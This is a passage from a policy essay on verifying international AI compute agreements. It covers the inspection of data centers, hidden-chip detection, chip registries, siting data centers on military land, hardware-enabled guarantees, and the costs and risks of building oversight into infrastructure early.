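If inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This rule lets the draft cover existing chips that were built without oversight in mind, because chips that are switched off need no special features. But a shutdown could be extremely expensive. By Cankaya's estimate of what GPUs earn, a site with 200,000 of them would lose $9.4 billion if they were off for 120 days, which is roughly what Colossus 1 cost, so owners would have a strong reason to install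 whatever the inspectors asked for.

A veto could also prevent a shutdown. The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Under the current draft, either country could apparently block an order to switch off its own data centers, leaving the other to respond with sanctions or stronger measures.

The same two governments would have to agree on any amendment, while other members could only recommend one. The treaty would have no end date, and a country that left would have to give a year's notice and then remove or disable its covered clusters. Scher and colleagues think making the treaty hard to amend would protect the rules from short-term pressure to weaken them, but it would also make bad rules hard to correct. A country such as the UAE could spend decades under an inspection system designed by two other countries.

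The draft assumed that inspectors could concentrate on training, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much just by running. That assumption is outdated now that AI systems do a growing share of the research. Inspectors might have to examine what permitted models are being asked to do, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than detecting a new training run.

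### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such treaties into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitored sites.

As a crude last resort for the first two tasks, governments can cut the power to a monitored site and halt production at the few factories able to make advanced chips. They have no equivalent for chips they don't know about. Hidden chips also get harder to find as the amount of computing power that matters shrinks, because a small facility has fewer staff, leaves fewer records and looks more like an ordinary building. Chips that inspectors already monitor stay monitored however small that amount becomes.

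Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. This total closely matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, so it probably measures computing power rather than the number of physical chips.

| | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| In identified facilities | About 3 | 15% |

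A government could narrow the gap between 78% and 15% by ordering companies to disclose where their chips are. Epoch AI relied on public sources and searched only for large facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a named company, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit holds only if the named companies declare everything they own, and the American and Chinese governments would each doubt that the other's companies had done so.

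Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, a computer program missed only four data centers in its sample, all below that size. Including smaller data centers also steeply increases the number of places to check. By one 2023 estimate, the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, many of them without AI chips.

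The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten left out the legal and sovereignty disputes that could keep inspectors from visiting a suspicious building.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's training limit. Two of the eight proposals ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would take more than three years to reach that level but only 1.2 days to reach 10^24. Satellites could therefore contribute much to enforcing the higher limit but little to enforcing the lower one. Better algorithms, and training runs split among several undetected sites, would reduce the higher limit's advantage over time.

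Other evidence could fill some of the gap. Baker and colleagues note that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so the records of companies that supply them could reveal an undeclared site. An implausible declaration would be another clue, such as an AI company's claim that it used $1 billion worth of computing power on weather simulations. Inspectors could also compare a declared building with its plans to look for undeclared rooms, as nuclear inspectors did with a laser scanner at Rokkasho.

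### Records of sale and resale

If governments tracked every new chip successfully, they would need to search for hidden ones mainly when the treaty began. That search would depend heavily on records that predate the treaty. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. They expect even secret government projects bought their chips through channels that left a trace.

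These records are most reliable for the first sale. Afterwards, a buyer may resell the chips, move them or go out of business. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that mostly reflects how poor the records are.

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, and would be updated at every resale. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated one as highly feasible within a year. They would rather track chips than data centers, because fewer than 20 factories made the chips, while more than 80% of data center power went to computing other than AI. Inspecting every large data center would mean visiting many unrelated to AI, including some that run classified networks.

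If a registry covered all new chips from January 2027 and the stock kept growing at its current pace, most of the world's AI computing power would be registered within a year. But the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents already in use would stay unregistered until their owners reported them. Large companies could report theirs whenever a law required it. A chip resold by several short-lived companies might be impossible to trace, because those companies might no longer exist.

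The tracking measures now planned in the United States apply only to chips abroad. A registry that also covered American data centers would make later retrofits quicker. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that governments could fit existing chips with stronger monitoring hardware in one to two years if they were already tracking them.

### Concentration or dispersal

Companies already keep most of their AI chips in relatively few large data centers. The draft relies on this to bring most of the world's AI computing power under monitoring in the treaty's first days. Scher and Thiergart would encourage further physical concentration, for example by offering tax incentives to universities and startups that house their chips in large facilities. They would leave ownership and access spread among many users.

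Concentrated chips are also easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a country planning to break the treaty would know that others could disable its data centers. A government that fears attack may prefer to spread out its chips, as the UAE reportedly plans to do with Stargate UAE. A register of exact locations could also make governments fear attack, although large sites are already visible from space. The United States and the Soviet Union handled a similar problem in their 1991 arms treaty by keeping the coordinates of their missile sites in a classified annex.

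Dispersing chips is harder to reverse than concentrating them. A company can split up a large cluster by shipping chips to new sites, but recombining many small clusters requires finding them all and having somewhere to put them.

### Data centers on military and nuclear land

Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities. Foreign inspectors counting chips there might learn military secrets unrelated to AI, so the host government would have good reason to keep them out.

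The United States is moving in the opposite direction. In November 2026, the Army invited companies to lease land for power plants and data centers at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

Two earlier Army projects are further along. *以土地换算力*, a Chinese article by 李 that draws on the Financial Times, describes plans for projects costing about $2 billion each at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The developers would pay for everything and give the Army computing power in return for land. In the long term, the Army plans to combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and power generation on the same campus.

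The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI projects in 2025, some with a long history of nuclear weapons work. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons has picked a company to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own power (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). Ignoring cooling, 2 gigawatts could run about 1.6 million H100s, or 3% of the computing power estimated to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. Another company plans a $100 billion campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky (Tamborrino, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, 2026).

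Security is part of the reason for these plans. Military bases have guards and controlled entrances, which help keep out thieves and saboteurs. The Army also wants each leased site to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to operate for three months without outside supplies. These measures would benefit a data center that supports military operations.

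But much of the appeal is land and speed. Converge Digest lists available land, grid access and security among the Energy Department's reasons for choosing its four sites. Officials also hope to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). A commercial data center could have guards and backup power without being on a base.

The advice against military siting applies more strongly to some of these places than others. Paducah's enrichment plant has closed, so a fenced campus there might reveal little to a visitor from abroad. Dugway, where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons, would be much harder to open to foreign visitors. Fort Bliss could be harder still if commercial AI chips shared buildings or networks with military systems.

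The draft would allow lighter checks at sites sensitive for national security, with more automated equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. That may be the only way to get intelligence agencies and armed forces to accept a treaty. But lighter checks would also give both countries a reason to put their most important AI chips on military land, where the other side would see less. Scher and colleagues recognize that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if members thought it unfair.

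A 1987 arms treaty offers a partial solution. For 13 years, it let inspectors monitor the perimeter of former missile factories without going inside. They could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. A similar arrangement at a data center could show whether chips were leaving, and taps on cables could monitor some of the outgoing data. Inspectors would still need other evidence of what the chips were computing.

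Separate entrances, fences and networks would make such an arrangement easier, and the Army could require them before it signed the leases. A 25-year lease that began in 2027 would run until 2052, long enough for four generations of six-year servers. Federal plans can still change before then. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Energy Department has stopped pursuing the private proposals it requested for its Tennessee site, at least for now.

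### Can political will replace preparation?

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often use physical access in place of technology that isn't ready, if they are determined enough. They have in mind something like the American response to the September 11 attacks, but worldwide. The draft treaty relies on the same idea.

Monitoring existing chips works best at large, known data centers. Without requiring new chips, governments could order companies to admit inspectors, override leases that left out inspection rights, and switch off whatever the inspectors could not check.

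But Scher and Thiergart also list measures that need to start early, including centralizing and tracking existing chips, which the treaty text would give governments 120 days to finish. A checking facility that both sides trust could take years of joint work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to develop secure processors that owners could add to existing equipment, and two to five years to design new chips with stronger security and get them into widespread use.

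The draft's schedule assumes that governments have done much of the preparation before the first day. They would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training staff and preparing sites to receive chips. It takes about five people to keep one post occupied around the clock, so keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at each of 500 large data centers would require 5,000 trained people on the first day.

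Without that preparation, determined governments could still act, but they would have to switch off many more chips while they trained inspectors and installed equipment. A government frightened enough to sign the treaty might accept that, but it would also worry more about a rival's secret project and so demand better evidence that no chips were missing. Determined governments could make companies hand over every record they had, but could not recover information that nobody had recorded.

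## Whether to build oversight in now or keep the choice open

Governments could make a later law or treaty easier to enforce by preparing data centers for inspection now, before they know whether they will want to inspect them. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. Some forms of oversight need physical preparation.
2. That preparation takes longer than a crisis would allow.
3. Making the same changes later would cost more.
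4. People already know enough to choose what to prepare.

These premises hold for some forms of oversight and fail for others, so the argument has to be tested feature by feature.

### How well the premises hold up

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with enough access can often do without special technology, which weakens the case for physical preparation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose the FlexHEG guarantee processor but concede that inspections, whistleblower rewards and ordinary intelligence work might make it unnecessary if the main governments trusted each other enough. The counterargument is that some violations leave nothing for an inspector to find. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden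 computation leaves no comparable physical trace in a data center. To check what chips computed, inspectors need records from devices that were running at the time.

The time needed to prepare verification equipment depends on whether it goes on the chip or outside it. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that rules on data center computation can't be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. It estimates that new on-chip features would take several years to spread, while devices outside the chip might need only several months of focused work.

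*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. If the boom continued and new chips outnumbered old ones within two years, the work could finish between mid-2030 and the start of 2033. The paper compares its estimates with how long a few companies will still dominate chipmaking. In its pessimistic case, governments lose the leverage to impose a new design by about 2032, and in its optimistic case by about 2036.

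A crisis could speed up work on verification. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led to quick cooperation, even between rivals. AI could also do much of the engineering. Petrie and colleagues imagine governments using AI systems to write the verification software and even more AI systems to check it. But urgency and AI labor would shorten design and negotiation more than manufacturing. They also might not produce trust, since Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying fully on verification devices before they had been in widespread use.

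Adding oversight features later is not always more expensive. Nvidia added location checks to existing chips through software, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that needs no newly designed technology. Waiting can save money because later designers know more about what to build, as might have been true for some of the instruments at Rokkasho. Liebowitz and Margolis ask for proof that a better choice was feasible, and this test applies to each feature separately. The evidence is good for optical fiber inside a building, because replacing it costs about ten times as much as buying the right fiber at the start. The evidence is better still for records of who bought which chips, because nobody may be able to reconstruct them later.

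The weakest premise is that people already know enough to choose.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge argued that governments can steer any new technology most easily at the start, when they know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the first half of this problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

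The political theorist Langdon Winner argued similarly the same year that early choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that legal institutions change more slowly than technology, which leaves even less time to fix a problem easily after learning about it.

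A reasonable design choice can quickly become outdated. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested developing chips that could run finished AI models but would be impractical for training new ones. If the danger came from training, inspectors could largely leave these chips alone. Developing and testing them would take at least two years, so if chipmakers had begun at once, the first designs might be ready about now. But AI research and reinforcement learning now depend heavily on running models, so the exempt chips could have been used for some of the work that governments most wanted to check. Scher and Thiergart had warned that running models might become dangerous, but nobody could know how soon that would matter.

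*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that acting early on limited information can prevent harm that better-informed action would come too late to stop. This is a good reason to prepare for damage that could spread suddenly, though it doesn't establish which device a builder should install. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, uses Collingridge's dilemma to frame the same question of when to act.

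*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* reports that Collingridge responded to the dilemma by favoring forms of governance that adapt to new evidence. In a data center, that would mean preferring preparations that work under many possible rules. For example, a spare cable route can serve whichever monitoring device inspectors eventually choose. A circuit that caps training computation is less flexible because it is designed around one theory of where the danger lies. O'Gara and colleagues similarly want researchers to develop tools and let governments decide later whether to use them.

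The dilemma applies to oversight systems too. They are easiest to redesign before anyone has seen how officials and companies will use them.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Suppose preparing a facility for later oversight costs $c$, adding the same capability afterwards costs $r$, and the chance of needing it is $p$. A builder who prepares pays $c$ for certain, and one who waits pays $r$ with probability $p$. Preparation is cheaper on average if

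$$c < p\,r, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{r}.$$

If preparation costs 1% of the facility's cost and a retrofit costs 10%, preparation saves money on average when the chance of needing a retrofit exceeds 10%. For a $10 billion facility, the choice at that threshold is between paying $100 million now and facing a 10% chance of paying $1 billion later. These figures are illustrative, but Cankaya's cost estimates for tap-compatible fiber have the same ratio and therefore the same threshold.

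The answer changes with the assumptions. Each row after the first in this table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Preparation pays if the chance of need exceeds |
|---|---|
| Preparation costs 1%, a retrofit costs 10% | 10% |
| A prepared site must still pay 2% to install the devices | 12.5% |
| Planners have only a 50% chance of preparing for the right devices | 20% |
| Delay during the retrofit causes harm worth another 10% | 5% |
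| Preparation creates a 1% chance of abuse that does harm equal to the facility's whole cost | 20% |

Lost business alone could cause the extra 10% harm from delay. Cankaya's estimate of GPU earnings implies that a large site loses about 0.8% of its construction cost for each day offline, so a 12-day shutdown would be enough. A dangerous AI project that went undetected during the delay could do far more damage, mostly to people other than the owner. An owner who ignores that damage will prepare less often than the public would want.

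Preparation is also worthwhile only if the need for oversight arises while the equipment is still in use. If the chance of needing oversight were 3% a year, it would be 9% over three years, 17% over six and 46% over 20. If preparation were worthwhile only when that chance exceeded 10%, it would make sense for a server that lasts six years but not for one that its owner replaces after three. The case would be clearest for a building, although money spent in 20 years is less of a burden than the same amount spent today.

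Nobody can measure the chance of an event with no close precedent, so the rule is most useful when even a small chance would justify the cost of preparing. A 1% requirement would be expensive across the whole industry. It would cost over $7 billion a year if applied to the $720 billion or more that the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

### How early oversight could go wrong

The 1% chance of abuse in the table is also invented, and it could be much too low for a system that both monitors and controls chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, acknowledge that issuing a separate license for each device would give a government substantial power over individual users. The government could use a safety system to shut down a critic's business or a rival country's data centers. Control of the signing keys could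 make that power hard to take away.

A vendor could also gain power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware features could help chip companies enforce their terms of service, for example against customers who link gaming GPUs together to train AI. They present this as a benefit that might persuade companies to adopt the features. But enforcement would hurt customers who chose gaming GPUs because they were cheaper, and give a dominant company another way to charge different buyers different prices.

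O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use careless designs to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Aarne and Petrie respond that determined governments can already watch people by other means, and that users of their verification devices would always know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful request. This second point is a good answer to the fear of secret monitoring, but it offers little protection where the government can make refusal a crime.

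An early system could also lock in the wrong measure of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could get around training thresholds by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller model that stays below the limit. Officials can amend a number in a regulation once they notice the problem, but if chips can record only the quantity the old rule used, a better rule may have to wait for new chips.

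Existing companies would help choose that first measure. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The study does not show that their testimony changed a law.

A mandate could protect incumbents even without lobbying. Nvidia already sells attestation for a whole rack, and its rivals have shown nothing comparable, so a law requiring it today would favor Nvidia. Aarne and Petrie point out that makers often build commercial security features into their other proprietary systems, which makes it hard for governments to require competitors to copy those features.

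Many countries would have little influence over these early choices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* supports governing AI through hardware, but cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. It warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can push users toward smuggled chips and unmonitored services and make their countries more dependent on foreign providers. A badly designed system could therefore reduce what inspectors can see.

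### Would the safeguards last?

Requiring several governments to approve each change is the most developed safeguard. Aarne and Petrie focus on a version in which each of a few major powers must sign, because under majority voting a coalition could, for instance, slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. But requiring unanimity lets the government most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

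If chip updates need approval from certain parties, those parties can together weaken or remove the rule that is meant to restrain them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that they could agree to an update that changes how chips accept later updates. Engineers could prevent this by building the approval rule permanently into the silicon, but then nobody could correct it if it turned out to be a mistake.

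Expiry dates can work for or against a chip's owner. If a law has an expiry date, officials lose the powers it gives them unless the legislature renews it. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the chip's firmware expires after a period such as three months, and the chip locks down unless the owner installs a new version. This keeps everyone on the current rules but makes owners depend on whoever signs the updates.

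Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group extend the old rules if the full group couldn't agree on new ones. That group could cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. Chips that kept working after their rules expired would protect owners better, but any government that wanted to escape the rules could then block their renewal.

A narrow scope may be the hardest safeguard to preserve. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to very large projects, and Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement features out of personal devices. But better algorithms will create pressure to cover smaller clusters, and scope can grow, as it did when the telephone wiretap law was extended to broadband. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks by small models would disrupt many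 harmless academic and business projects.

Open designs are more durable in one respect, because nobody can reliably withdraw a design once outsiders have copied it. A manufacturer could still keep its next-generation design closed. Publication also does not guarantee that reviewers will find every weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they recommend that rival countries justify each design choice to one another.

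David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG included rules limiting future rules, so that a later update could not, for example, force chips to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think such limits are probably infeasible in early versions. They also see "little guarantee" that the people in charge would choose to limit their own power. They prefer to protect privacy by having the devices verify claims without forcing updates on their owners.

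Leaving out a dangerous capability may protect people better than promising not to use it. A monitor that receives data over a one-way optical link cannot send a shutdown command back over it. A later government could add a return path, but technicians would have to change the equipment, which would make abuse harder and might alert the owner.

### Three policies

Governments could mandate oversight features now. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want to require them on exported chips, and Representative Foster wants chips to require a license to operate. Petrie and colleagues suggest creating demand for such features through export rules, purchases for high-security government systems and security standards for data centers. The evidence best supports a mandate where a feature already works. Nvidia's tracking software makes a location requirement credible, at least for cooperative owners,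 and smuggling is a specific reason to impose one.

The evidence for mandating stronger controls is much weaker. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) favors building license checks into chips, but acknowledges that flaws in the checks could block legitimate work and that leading chip designers would have to help. Petrie and colleagues note that AI chips have no suitable standard for tamper protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends that governments fund the missing research first, because unenforceable laws damage regulators' credibility.

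Funding only research and standards has broad support among people who work on verification. Baker and colleagues call for investment, pilot programs and tests by skilled attackers. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people planned verification methods for future treaties. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes speeding up the work through a defense contract with Nvidia, which the US government could compel the company to prioritize.

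Research keeps more choices open than a mandate and, as Petrie and colleagues argue, could improve the security of AI models even if no treaty followed. But companies would keep building during the research, and buildings finished without accessible cables would still lack them even if a prototype succeeded.

A third policy would require builders to design new data centers so that monitoring equipment could be installed later. Builders could route outside connections through a few accessible points, leave space and power for the equipment beside those points, and use fiber that works with network taps. Switching on any monitoring would require a separate law, with its own limits and right of appeal.

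Support for this policy is less direct and comes mainly from the IAEA's advice on nuclear plants and Cankaya's cost estimates for fiber. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes a related recommendation to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. Nuclear plants provide practical experience, but nobody has measured the savings from preparing an AI data center for monitors and then installing them.

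Any provision for later oversight should be as passive as possible. An intruder could do little with an empty cabinet or a spare fiber, but might do a great deal with a dormant off-switch in every chip, as intruders did with the unused wiretap feature in Greece. Leaving room for later oversight therefore suits buildings better than chips. Space on a chip for another government's key would make it easier to share control later, but it would also give a new power to anyone who could put a key there.

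These policies can be combined. A government could require location checks for exports, set passive standards for new buildings and fund research on stronger chip features. This looks better than choosing one policy for every layer, because the evidence and the danger of abuse differ so much from layer to layer. The main drawback is that chips sold during the research would lack the stronger features. A government that expected to need those features within a few years would have to accept this or mandate designs that nobody had tested against a determined state.
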